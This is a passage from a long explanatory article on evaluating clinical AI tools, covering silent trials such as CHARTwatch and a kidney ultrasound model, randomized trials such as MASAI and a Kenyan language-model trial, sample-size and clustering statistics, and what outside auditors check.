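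STAT News covered the panel in May 2026 in *How Stanford patients help expose ‘fault lines’ in health AI adoption*. According to Stanford Health Policy's *STAT Features Stanford’s Ethical Assessment Lab for AI in Health Care*, the article described patients reshaping decisions about alert fatigue, missed diagnoses and overnight blood draws. Patients are well placed to raise concerns about overnight blood draws, since measures of accuracy don't include lost sleep.

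After a year, Mello and colleagues judged that the panel gave useful advice without delaying assessments. Two of them run the panel and the other two are patients on it, so they are not neutral. An outsider could check their conclusion by counting how many recommendations hospital leaders followed and how many tools they changed or dropped as a result.

Critics worry that this kind of consultation can be token. *Perspective on patient and non-academic partner engagement* argues that researchers and technologists usually hold most of the power, and that patients often lack the resources to take part properly. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* warns that recruiting from advocacy groups favors people who understand health information, are comfortable with technology and already have good access to care.

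Stanford's training, payment and review of drafts address part of this criticism. But the panel's members came from an existing program for patient volunteers, and some had long careers in computer science. The panel also reviews tools that someone has already proposed, so patients have less say over which problems the hospital tries to solve. *A qualitative Interview Study Investigating Patient, Health Professional, and Developer Perspectives* recommends involving people throughout development instead of only at the end.

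Patients have a more formal role at the AI Centre for Value Based Healthcare, a UK consortium. They sit alongside clinicians, scientists and data protection experts on the committee that oversees its AI proposals, according to a guest article published by Understanding Patient Data.

### Freezing the system

Before testing starts, the developers should freeze the system by fixing and recording the version of the model, the code that prepares its inputs, the alert threshold and any rules for silencing repeat alerts. If they change any of these after seeing the results, the results apply only to the old version, and they may have tuned the new one to the test cases.

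Many published studies don't report which version of an AI product they tested. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covered 131 studies of 36 commercial AI products that analyze eye images. Only 27% of the studies reported the model version, so a hospital reading the others can't tell whether they tested the version it is being offered.

### Retrospective testing

Retrospective testing is cheap and fast because the outcomes are already known. CHARTwatch's developers used admissions from April 2011 to December 2019 and split them by date, so they could test the model on patients admitted later than those it was trained on. They left very short and very long stays out of the training data but kept them in the final test, since the live system would have to score those patients too.

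The stored records contained obvious errors, including a body temperature of 6,932 °C, so the developers trimmed the lowest and highest 1% of values for each measurement. For temperature, the upper limit was 38.3 °C. Trimming removes impossible readings, but it also discards real extremes, such as a fever of 40 °C, which may matter most in the sickest patients. An auditor could repeat the test with wider limits to see whether the model identifies more of the patients who deteriorate.

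The auditor should also check when each input becomes available. Sepsis Watch, like the first Epic Sepsis Model, uses antibiotics as an input, so a high score may partly reflect what doctors already suspect. Sendak and colleagues defend this choice by saying it made predictions more accurate. That is reasonable if staff want the best current estimate of risk, but the test should also report the accuracy of predictions made before treatment begins, as Kamran and colleagues did for Epic's model.

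Other checks deliberately make the data worse. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) recommends testing the system with different inputs missing and deciding in advance what it should do when a data source fails. For example, a system that normally reads clinical notes and vital signs could fall back on vital signs alone.

### Later patients and other hospitals

Bakumenko and colleagues also recommend testing on more recent patients and at other institutions. Testing on recent patients shows whether the system still works after changes in treatment and record-keeping, and testing at other hospitals shows whether it depends on local equipment and habits. A company that sells to hundreds of hospitals needs both tests, while a hospital that builds a tool for its own ward, as St. Michael's did, mainly needs the test on recent patients.

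The threshold should stay the same throughout, so that the test can reveal a drop in sensitivity like the hip fracture model's at Stanford.

### How a silent trial works

McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, define a silent trial as integrating an AI system into a hospital's working systems without affecting patient care. The software receives the same live data it would use after launch and calculates a score, but records it in a log that clinicians can't see. Once the patients' outcomes are known, researchers match the scores to them.

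Deaths and transfers to intensive care are easy to find in hospital records, but confirming sepsis usually requires a chart review, preferably by someone who doesn't know the model's score. During Sepsis Watch's three-month silent period, reviewers at Duke examined 50 cases after a 72-hour delay. When an outcome takes years to appear, *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an earlier, related one.

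Hiding the scores avoids a weakness of Wong and colleagues' study of live sepsis alerts, in which an alert could influence the outcome it was meant to predict. But good care can still distort the results. If doctors notice that a patient is getting worse and treat them in time to avoid intensive care, a silent alert for that patient counts as a false alarm.

Language models are harder to test silently because someone usually has to ask them a question. *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) describes one solution, which Singapore General Hospital used for a chatbot that advises on care around the time of surgery. Five nurses and five junior doctors made their decisions as usual and consulted the chatbot only afterwards, when those decisions were final. If they had asked a senior doctor, they then recorded whether the chatbot's advice matched the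 doctor's.

### What live data revealed in Toronto

CHARTwatch's silent trial began in November 2019. The hospital planned to run it for four months but extended it by six because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

The trial uncovered problems that had not shown up in the stored data. Early versions of the model used medications and nurses' notes, but the live connections to those databases were unreliable. The developers removed both inputs without affecting performance. The hospital also switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein that indicates heart damage, so the developers had to add code to rescale the results. When the pandemic moved patients to other wards and created new clinical teams, the developers had to change how the software identified its patients and whom it alerted.

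Delays are another common problem. Suppose a nurse takes blood at 8:00 and the laboratory reports the result at 9:30. If the stored record shows only the earlier time, a retrospective test gives the model the result 90 minutes too soon. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* proposes a silent trial for a different alert and includes a check for such delays. CHARTwatch can also use data up to three hours old if a download fails.

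Pou-Prom and colleagues then measured the model's performance on patients from January to May 2020, and again after launch:

| | Target | Silent period | First 19 months of live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 31% | 27% |
| False alerts per correct alert | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Patients with a bad outcome whom the model classed as high risk | No target reported | 53% | 56% |

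These figures count all four outcomes used in training. For death or intensive care alone, the positive predictive value in the silent period was only 17%. The AUC for predicting these two outcomes was 0.79 at any point in the stay but 0.63 within the next 48 hours, which is closer to what a doctor responding to an alert needs to know.

The hospital launched the system even though it had missed its target. This was defensible, because its 2.3 false alerts for each correct one were close to the two that clinicians had asked for. In live use, the system sent an average of only 2.6 alerts a day for about 84 patients. But nearly half of the patients with a bad outcome in the silent period were never classed as high risk, so staff could not assume that a patient without an alert was safe.

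### A file format that broke the model

A silent trial at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children uncovered a much more serious failure. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that predicts from ultrasound images which infants with swollen kidneys will need surgery for a blockage. The clinical team treated the infants as usual while separate researchers recorded the model's predictions.

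| Test | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of stored images | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, with age and side of the body added | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, with the image format corrected | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

The model's sensitivity was 100% in the first silent trial only because it flagged every kidney. The researchers first suspected a change in the patients, because the infants in the trial were younger than those in the training data and more of the blocked kidneys were on the right. But giving the model each infant's age and the side of the kidney made almost no difference.

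The main cause was the image file format. The training images were JPEGs, which discard fine detail to save space, while the new ones were PNGs, which keep it. Saving the new images as JPEGs restored most of the model's performance. The original test could not have revealed this fault because its images were also JPEGs.

The researchers had used the first trial to find the fault, so they needed new patients to check the repair. They ran a second trial with 711 images from 202 patients. Infants with this condition typically have an ultrasound every three to six months, so an auditor would want to confirm that no child appeared in both the retraining data and the second trial.

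In the second trial, only about one in five of the flagged images showed a kidney that needed surgery, but almost none of the unflagged ones did. The model therefore looks more useful for sparing infants unnecessary tests than for deciding who needs an operation.

Kwong and colleagues also checked for bias, which many silent trials don't do. They reported sensitivity above 90% and specificity above 50% in every group, although their results give a specificity of 48% for infants with swelling only on the left. The reported sensitivity for girls was 100%, but only six of the girls' images showed a blocked kidney, so the result is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 61%.

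The researchers also used the trial to ask families about AI. Of the 44 who responded, 68% supported its use in their child's care. Some of the others feared it would replace contact with the doctor, and some felt they didn't know enough about it.

### Choosing settings in Greater Manchester

Silent trials can also help a hospital decide how to configure a product it has bought. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) ran Annalise.ai's chest x-ray software silently across seven National Health Service (NHS) trusts. The software can detect 124 findings, and the trusts had to decide which should move an x-ray up the reading queue.

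The researchers tested three settings of the software on 13,802 x-rays that family doctors requested in June and July 2024. To measure sensitivity, they also ran it on earlier x-rays from 1,282 people known to have lung cancer.

| Findings that give an x-ray priority | Known cancers flagged | Live x-rays flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| 32 | 95.9% | 21.6% |
| 41 | 97.3% | 37.9% |

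The trusts' clinicians chose which 32 of the 41 findings would put an x-ray in the priority queue. Using all 41 would have caught 18 more of the 1,282 known cancers but added about 2,250 x-rays to the queue in two months. The clinicians could not have measured that extra workload from stored cancer cases alone.

The trial provides much less evidence about missed cancers in live patients, because the researchers did not follow those patients up and instead assumed that 1% had a cancer visible on the x-ray. On that assumption, 99.95% of the unflagged patients were free of visible cancer, but the figure would have been 99% even if the software had flagged nobody.

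The original x-ray report for each known cancer had also noted something that needed follow-up, so the 95.9% doesn't show whether the software finds cancers that radiologists overlook. This limitation matters less for a tool that only changes the order in which radiologists read x-rays. The research team included people from Annalise.ai, so an independent auditor might want to repeat the analysis.

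### CANAIRI and the 2026 review

These three trials measured different things, which seems to be typical. In a 2026 *Nature Health* review, Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues found large differences in how researchers run silent trials and judge the results. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), some trials used measures with little clinical value, and others gave no details of how the model performed in the clinic. There are no formal guidelines for silent trials.

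An international group called CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, is trying to write some. In its founding paper, McCradden and colleagues argue that hospitals run too few silent trials and rarely use them to check fairness or involve patients. McCradden, who helped run the silent kidney trial that revealed a serious fault, wants such trials to be mandatory before hospitals adopt an AI tool.

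Checking fairness takes longer than checking overall accuracy. Duke's emergency department saw 39,918 adults in six months of 2018, of whom 2,593 had sepsis and about 6% were Hispanic. If Hispanic patients had sepsis at the average rate, a three-month silent trial would include about 76 of them with sepsis. A measured sensitivity of 60% would then have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so even a busy hospital could miss a substantial gap in sensitivity between Hispanic patients and others.

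There is still little evidence that silent trials prevent harm. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) found only 18 eligible studies evaluating clinical AI after development, and silent trials were one of the five types of evidence it included. The kidney model is a convincing example of a failure caught in time, but researchers may be less likely to publish a silent trial that missed a failure.

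### Hiding a correct alarm

A silent trial can show whether an alert would have come before staff began treatment, but not how clinicians will respond to the output. They may ignore correct alerts or trust wrong ones, and only studies of live use can measure this.

During a silent trial, clinicians don't see the software's output even when it is right. In the Greater Manchester trial, the software had a "critical" category for findings that might need urgent action. Clinicians couldn't see those results, so the patients waited for their x-rays to be read in the usual way.

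The main argument for hiding alerts is that nobody yet knows whether they deserve attention, and patients still receive normal care without them. When the kidney model first ran on live data, it flagged every infant. If doctors had seen and trusted its output, they might have ordered painful tests for children who didn't need them. Showing some of the alerts would also make the results harder to interpret, because treatment prompted by the alerts could change the outcomes being measured.

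Researchers who read the log may realize that a particular patient is in danger, and it would be hard to justify keeping quiet for the sake of cleaner data. Duke told the project's leaders to contact the clinical team if a patient needed immediate action. But sepsis can kill within hours, so a warning delayed by 72 hours would often come too late. Reviewing the most urgent alerts sooner would protect more patients, and the researchers could analyze the results with and without the patients for whom they intervened.

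Hiding alerts also becomes harder to justify as evidence accumulates that they are correct. This is a good reason to set the trial's length in advance and extend it only for a stated purpose.

Hospitals often run silent trials without asking patients for consent. The Hospital for Sick Children's ethics review did not require consent from parents, and the Manchester trusts treated their trial as a service evaluation that needed no formal ethics approval. Asking thousands of people would be slow, and refusals could make the sample less representative. But patients may object to having their records processed by software companies' products. Bramley and colleagues considered patient involvement unnecessary because the software did not affect care. A small group of patients could at least have advised on how to tell the public about the trial.

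### Setting the stopping rule in advance

People who have spent years building a system may be tempted to interpret a borderline result generously. Before the silent trial, the team should therefore agree on and write down the minimum sensitivity, the maximum number of alerts and the largest acceptable gap between patient groups. An auditor can then compare the decision to launch with these limits.

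The rule also has to allow for chance. Suppose clinicians will accept no more than two false alerts for each correct one, so at least 33% of alerts must be correct. In the silent trial, 150 patients trigger alerts and 46 of the alerts are correct, or 31%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 38%, so the system may or may not meet the standard. At CHARTwatch's later rate of alerts, collecting this much evidence would take about two months. The team could extend the trial or raise the alert threshold, but a new threshold would need testing on new patients.

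Performance figures alone may not be enough to decide whether to switch a system on. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an early example, in which clinicians spent February and March 2009 reviewing a sepsis alert's overall performance and individual cases. They then agreed to switch it on and chose the threshold. Reviewing individual cases can show, for example, that most of the correct alerts were for patients whom staff were already treating.

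A system that passes can go live in stages. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* proposes starting with a few beds or a single unit, naming the staff who will receive the alerts, and setting further rules for stopping. CHARTwatch started with two of the ward's seven medical teams in August 2020 and was fully running by October 20.

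## Prospective studies and randomized trials

A silent trial ends when the hospital lets clinicians see the system's output. From then on the system can affect patients, so researchers have to study the clinicians and the software together. They usually begin with a small, closely supervised study in live care, then run a larger trial that compares care with and without the system. Both are prospective studies, meaning that researchers plan them before collecting the data and follow patients forward in time.

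### Small studies in live care

DECIDE-AI is a guideline for reporting small, early-stage clinical studies. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) set out its 27 items in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* after consulting 151 experts from 18 countries. The items cover the system's usefulness and safety, how people use it, and what researchers need to know before they design a larger trial.

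The guideline treats clinicians, as well as patients, as study participants because the same software may help an experienced doctor and confuse a new one. Researchers should report how they chose and trained the clinicians, how often the clinicians consulted the system, and how their performance changed with practice. They should also report how often and why clinicians departed from the system's recommendations. That rate is hard to interpret unless researchers also follow up the patients whose alerts the clinicians dismissed.

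Researchers should also define in advance what counts as a significant error, then report how often errors occurred, what caused them, whether anyone could correct them and how they could affect patients. A study of 100 patients will reveal only common harms, but it can quickly expose practical problems. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) describes software for detecting diabetic eye disease that had matched specialists on stored images. In Thai clinics, poor lighting and slow internet connections caused it to reject images or time out, which disrupted the nurses' work.

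Vasey and colleagues made a comparison group optional at this stage, since small studies can rarely show whether a system improves care. They also allowed developers to modify the system during the study if they report each change, its timing and its effect. This makes sense while the team is still fixing problems, but the results then come from several versions, so the team should freeze one before the main trial.

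The guideline has no items on whether users trust the system or can interpret its output, because the experts knew of no accepted way to measure either. Vasey and colleagues also point out that a study can report all 27 items and still be badly designed.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when their own judgment or the evidence should have overruled it. It can be hard to notice because a system may cause this kind of error while improving accuracy overall. Suppose doctors diagnose 1,000 patients, and the software is right about 900 of them:

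| Correct diagnoses | Software right (900 patients) | Software wrong (100 patients) | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Doctors who see the output | 855 | 60 | 915 |

The software raises the doctors' overall accuracy from 80% to 91.5%. But when it is wrong, their accuracy falls from 80% to 60%. If most of its errors affect one group of patients, that group could be worse off even though average accuracy has improved.

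To measure automation bias, researchers need to know how clinicians would have done on the same cases without the software. They can't ethically show doctors deliberately wrong answers about patients they are treating, so they may have to use stored cases. In live care, they can count how often staff accepted an output that later proved wrong, although some of them would have made the same mistake without the software.

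A trial that compares the software with doctors working separately can't detect this bias. Results can also depend on when a study is run, because clinicians adjust their trust in a system as they gain experience with it. Staff may check everything in the first few weeks but have stopped checking a year later.

### Choosing what to randomize

To find out whether patients do better with a system, researchers must compare them with similar patients treated without it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, including in ways nobody has measured. Researchers can randomize patients, the staff or wards that treat them, or the dates on which different sites start using the system.

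| What chance decides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the system is used for each patient | Most information from a given number of patients | Clinicians treat patients in both groups and may carry over what they learn |
| Which clinicians or wards get the system | Less carry-over between groups | Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so the trial needs more of them |
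| The order in which sites start using it (a stepped-wedge trial) | Every site eventually gets the system | Anything else that changes over time can look like an effect of the system |

Carry-over between groups is called contamination. Suppose doctors learn from a sepsis alert to recognize an early sign they used to miss. They will then notice it in patients without alerts too, and the trial will underestimate the benefit. If the system would cut missed cases from 10% to 6%, but a quarter of the comparison patients get the same benefit through contamination, the comparison group's rate falls to 9%. The measured difference shrinks from four percentage points to three, and the trial needs about two-thirds more patients to detect it.

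In trials of language models, contamination can also occur when clinicians in the comparison group use a public chatbot on their phones. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends monitoring such use and choosing the unit of randomization to match how effects spread. For example, if doctors on a ward discuss their patients with one another, randomizing whole wards is better than randomizing individual doctors.

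In a stepped-wedge trial, all sites begin without the system and switch it on in random order. A hospital might start with three wards and add three more every two months. This design suits a hospital that has already decided to install the system. But if the rollout begins in winter and ends in summer, patients may do better because fewer have flu. Researchers can adjust for such trends by comparing wards that have switched with wards that haven't at the same date. The adjustment gets harder towards the end, when few wards are left to switch.

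### The cost of clustering

Patients treated by one clinician are not fully independent, because they share that clinician's habits and skill. If a careless doctor happens to land in the comparison group, dozens of patients get worse care for a reason unrelated to the AI system. Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of patients per clinician and *ρ* is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clinicians. With 50 patients per clinician and a *ρ* of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. A trial with 2,000 patients therefore carries as much information as one with about 580 independent patients.

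Adding clinicians recovers this information much faster than adding patients to each clinician:

| Clinicians | Patients per clinician | Total patients | Equivalent number of independent patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 580 |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 670 |
| 80 | 50 | 4,000 | 1,160 |
| 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 1,670 |

With 40 clinicians, the trial could never provide more information than 800 independent patients would (40 divided by 0.05), however many people each clinician treated. An auditor should check that the researchers allowed for clustering when they analyzed the data as well as when they planned the trial. If they analyzed all 2,000 patients as independent, their confidence intervals would be about half as wide as they should be.

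### Final results of the MASAI mammography trial

MASAI, the Swedish trial of mammogram-reading software, randomized individual women. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that 105,934 women aged 40 to 74 took part. Only exams with a risk score of 10 out of 10 went to two radiologists. Lund University, whose researchers led the trial with public and charitable funding, says the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

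The early results showed that radiologists found more cancers with less work. The final results, from Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, add the interval cancers. These are cancers that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening, after the screening itself found nothing. They are a better test of safety, because some of them are cancers that the radiologists missed. Particle News gives the main figures, shown here with the earlier detection rates:

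| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 81% | 74% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The 12% fall in interval cancers emphasized in news reports is uncertain. It represents roughly 82 interval cancers compared with 93, in groups of about 53,000 women each, and a simple 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* more cautiously describes the numbers as comparable. The reported falls in large tumors (21%) and aggressive ones (27%) are based on even fewer cases.

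The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that AI-supported reading was not worse than standard reading by more than a set margin. The results are good evidence for that. Radiologists read far fewer exams without a clear increase in missed cancers.

How much the women benefited is less clear. AI-supported reading found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared in the following two years. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms in that time. Some would probably have become dangerous later, so finding them early may save lives. Others might never have caused illness, and those women may have had surgery or radiotherapy they didn't need. Such overdiagnosis also inflates the 81% figure, because harmless cancers count as successes. Later screening rounds could help show which kind of cancer the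 software mainly finds. If it mainly finds dangerous cancers sooner, women in the AI group should have fewer cancers in those rounds.

The other measured harm was small, at about one additional false positive per 1,000 women.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

The primary care trial mentioned at the start took place at Penda Health, a network of clinics around Nairobi. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to check clinicians' notes for mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of the tool in live care, explains that it runs at key points in a visit, such as when the clinician records a diagnosis. Several of that study's authors worked for Penda, so a more independent test was valuable.

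For *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April 22 and July 16, 2025. They randomized the 103 clinical officers who treated the patients, mid-level practitioners who provide much of Kenya's primary care. One group saw a green, yellow or red alert from the AI tool and decided whether to act on it (epocrates). The other group used the same record software with the tool switched off (ReachMD).

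The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others, which was not a significant difference, according to ReachMD. But blinded reviewers rated the notes of clinicians with the tool as more complete, and their diagnoses and treatment plans as more appropriate. Spending on antibiotics was also lower in the group with the tool.

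The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes the tool as safe, but the treatment failure data support this only moderately. If the groups were the same size and patients were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.4 percentage points fewer failures with the tool to 0.8 points more. However, patients were clustered by clinician, with about 94 each, and even a small intracluster correlation (*ρ*) of 0.01 would widen the interval to between 0.6 points fewer and 1.0 points more. The result is therefore compatible with both a useful reduction in failures and an increase of almost half.

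The trial had too few failures to reliably detect a real benefit. Showing that the tool reduced failures from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 21,600 independent patients, more than twice as many as took part.

Two weeks may also be too short to see some benefits. One clinician, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had prompted a referral for a child who would otherwise have "just gone home". A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment, and the child may need surgery. Missing such a diagnosis might not count as a treatment failure within 14 days. However, this is a single anecdote, and it is not known how often the tool's advice led to a needless referral.

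This trial is a good reason not to judge a system only by the quality of clinicians' decisions. The reviewers' assessment of the notes and treatment plans was clearly favorable, so a study that measured nothing else would have reported a success. Better decisions may still have helped patients in ways the trial couldn't detect, but this hasn't been shown.

### How many products have trials

Most AI products on the US market have no comparable evidence. In Abulibdeh and colleagues' census of 1,357 authorized devices, 34 had a linked trial and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Only three had a trial whose main outcome was patient-centered, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. The 1,059 radiology devices had three linked trials among them.

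Nine of the 34 trials reported a subgroup analysis. Five compared results by sex, four by age, three by race or ethnicity, and none by language. So for most products, a hospital can't determine even from the few published trials whether the system works equally well for all its patients.

To find the trials, the researchers automatically collected registration numbers from the FDA's device summaries. They then searched PubMed for publications that mentioned those numbers, and ran a separate search for the devices' names alongside terms such as "mortality". They extracted the details of each trial from the registry by hand.

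This method can miss trials that began after the product reached the market, and it seems to have missed MASAI. MASAI tested Transpara, which has FDA clearance, only in Sweden, and the census lists no trials run in a single country outside the US. The true number of devices with trials is therefore higher than 34, but it would have to be many times higher to change the overall finding.

In other ways the census can overstate the evidence. Four of the 34 trials were retrospective, although the paper's summary calls all of them prospective. The researchers classified outcomes from the registry, so a device could count among the three before its trial had produced any results. The census had no comparison group of devices without AI, so it doesn't show whether AI products have weaker evidence than other medical devices.

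*The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (Rokach, 2026) used language models to identify 8,532 AI studies on ClinicalTrials.gov, the main US trial registry, and sort them by type. About 30.5% were randomized. The median study enrolled 193 people, and 35% enrolled fewer than 100.

Many of these studies can't show whether patients benefit, because the registry also accepts observational studies. Rokach classified 38% as retrospective validation and 21% as silent evaluation. Academic or nonprofit institutions sponsored 83% of the studies, whereas companies sponsored nearly all the trials in the census. Most AI research in the registry therefore seems to come from outside the companies that sell the products.

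These shares are approximate. Some figures differ between the paper's summary and its main text. For example, the share of studies from Western Europe, North America and East Asia is 86% in one and 81% in the other. Ear, nose and throat medicine has the most studies of any specialty, with 1,994 compared with 1,295 for cancer, which is surprising enough to suggest that the models misclassified some of them.

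Some of the registered trials remove the clinician from the decision. In one, an algorithm adjusts a sedative's dose during surgical abortions, and the researchers compare it with experienced anesthesiologists. Because no doctor approves each dose, there are no overrides to count, and safety depends on monitoring and on someone being ready to take over.

### Proposed phases and minimum sizes

New drugs go through phases of testing, and several researchers want something similar for clinical AI. Jacqueline You and colleagues proposed a four-phase scheme for hospitals in 2025, which Anbil and Khot (2026), in *Safe And Scalable AI Deployment For Clinical Trials*, summarize. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three phases tied to the regulator's decision. The same phase number means different things in the two schemes:

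| Stage | Abulibdeh and colleagues | You and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Before live use | Phase 0, before clearance: retrospective tests on representative data, with results by demographic group | Phase 1, safety: tests on stored records or in silent mode |
| First live use | Phase 1, around clearance: at least 500 patients in normal clinical work, with measures of safety and usability | Phase 2, efficacy: live data, with little or no output visible to staff |
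| Comparison | Phase 2, after clearance: at least 2,000 patients at several centers, with patient-centered outcomes and planned subgroup analyses | Phase 3, effectiveness: wider use, compared with current care |
| Afterwards | Continued monitoring, with no phase number | Phase 4: monitoring |

The hospital scheme also covers software that doesn't count as a medical device, such as a tool that drafts notes, but it sets no minimum sizes. The census paper's scheme is easier to enforce because it gives specific numbers, but it would let companies sell a product before anyone knew whether it helped patients. That may be acceptable if the company must finish the outcome trial by a fixed date or lose permission to sell the product.

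Neither minimum is large enough to rule out serious harm in a minority group. A group that makes up 12% of the population would contribute about 60 of the 500 patients, and about 120 to each arm of a randomized trial of 2,000. If 10% of patients normally have a bad outcome, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 14% across all patients. Within the minority group, the rate would have to reach about 23% for the same chance of detection. Detecting a rise to 15% in that group as reliably would require more than 11,000 patients in total, or oversampling of the group.

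Abulibdeh and colleagues defend the figure of 500 by pointing out that most current trials are smaller. That shows 500 would be an improvement, but not that it is enough. A better rule would set a minimum number of patients, or of bad outcomes, for each group that matters, and derive the total from those minimums.

### Software that changes faster than trials

Many researchers think ordinary trials are too slow for AI. Fosset and colleagues argue that a trial typically takes a year or more, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. The Kenyan trial, for example, tested GPT-4o, and OpenAI had released several newer models by the time the results appeared in June 2026.

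But most of the delay came after enrollment. The researchers enrolled all 9,691 people in 12 weeks, then spent most of the following year on follow-up, analysis and publication. Companies and journals could shorten that part without weakening the trial. MASAI took much longer because it had to count the cancers that appeared in the two years after screening, and no trial design can shorten that wait.

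Fosset and colleagues also warn that medicine can change during a trial. They say the 2016 change in the international definition of sepsis would have confounded any trial under way at the time. This is a danger for a stepped-wedge trial, in which more sites use the system as the trial goes on. It is much less serious when both groups run at the same time, because researchers can apply one definition to everyone throughout.

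When a system changes rapidly, researchers can use an adaptive platform trial, which keeps a single protocol and comparison group running while they add new versions of the system and drop old ones under rules set in advance. During the COVID-19 pandemic, platform trials such as RECOVERY tested several treatments at once and produced answers in months instead of years, according to *The Paediatric Intensive Care Adaptive Platform Trial (PIVOTAL)*.

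COVID-19 suited platform trials better than clinical AI usually would. Hospitals had huge numbers of patients with one disease, and many died within weeks, so the trials quickly had enough deaths to compare treatments. A platform for clinical AI would usually have fewer bad outcomes, and every new version would split the patients into smaller groups. Repeated analysis also raises the risk of a false result. If researchers tested the accumulating data five times, using the usual 5% threshold each time, the overall risk would be about 14%. Adaptive trials need stricter thresholds to prevent this. *AI as an intervention* questions whether even adaptive trials can keep up, and also suggests micro-randomization, in which chance decides repeatedly, for example at each alert, whether staff see the output. This works best for effects that appear soon afterwards.

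Fosset and colleagues would allow updates during a trial, but only within agreed limits. In their example, a sepsis model becomes poorly calibrated for patients aged 70 or over. The hospital turns off alerts for those patients, corrects the model, runs it silently for seven days and turns the alerts back on. Pausing the alerts is sensible, but seven days may be too short to test the corrected model. If the hospital treated 20 older patients with sepsis that week and the model caught 16 of them, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

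They would also match the amount of testing to the risk. New or high-risk systems would need trials, while low-risk ones that had performed steadily at outside hospitals could go straight to monitoring. This would focus effort where it matters, provided that someone other than the developer judges the risk. Even software that only changes the order in which radiologists read x-rays can do harm, because a patient whose cancer it misses will wait longer for a diagnosis.

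The argument from speed works best against requiring a new trial after every update, but it is a weak reason to run no trials at all. A trial of one version can show how clinicians respond to alerts and whether earlier warnings lead to better treatment, and much of that may hold for the next version. Skipping trials is also risky. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a study by Lee and colleagues that found recalls for 6% of 950 AI devices, nearly half of them within a year of clearance.

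### What an outside auditor adds

Even a randomized trial can mislead if the people running it have a stake in the result. An outside auditor can start by comparing the published report with the protocol the researchers registered beforehand. If the main outcome in the protocol was deaths within 30 days but the paper leads with faster antibiotic treatment, the researchers may have switched to a result they liked better. The auditor should also check whether the number of patients, the subgroups and the software version match the protocol.

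Two guidelines from 2020 list what trial protocols and reports should contain. SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol, which should describe the system's intended use, its inputs, how clinicians will interact with it and how the team will handle updates. CONSORT-AI covers the final report and adds 14 items to the standard checklist for randomized trials, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* explains. These items include the algorithm's version and how people used it. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, researchers should also report the skills users need and an analysis of the system's errors.

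The auditor can then check the outcomes. Deaths are hard to dispute, but deciding whether a treatment failed takes judgment, and someone who knows which patients had the AI system may be biased. Independent assessors who don't know can judge the cases, and the auditor can re-examine a sample. The auditor also needs to check how many patients dropped out. In a trial where about 2% of treatments fail, losing contact with 3% of patients could hide more failures than the researchers recorded.

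Error analysis matters most when a trial finds no overall difference. If a tool prevents 30 treatment failures and causes 30 others, the two groups would have the same failure rate, and the comparison would show neither the benefit nor the harm. An auditor could look for this by reading the record of each failure alongside a log of what the clinician saw on the screen. A failure after the tool wrongly showed a green light points to a fault in the model. A failure after the clinician dismissed a red alert may call for better clinician training or fewer false alarms.

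## Who carries out audits, who pays and what force they have

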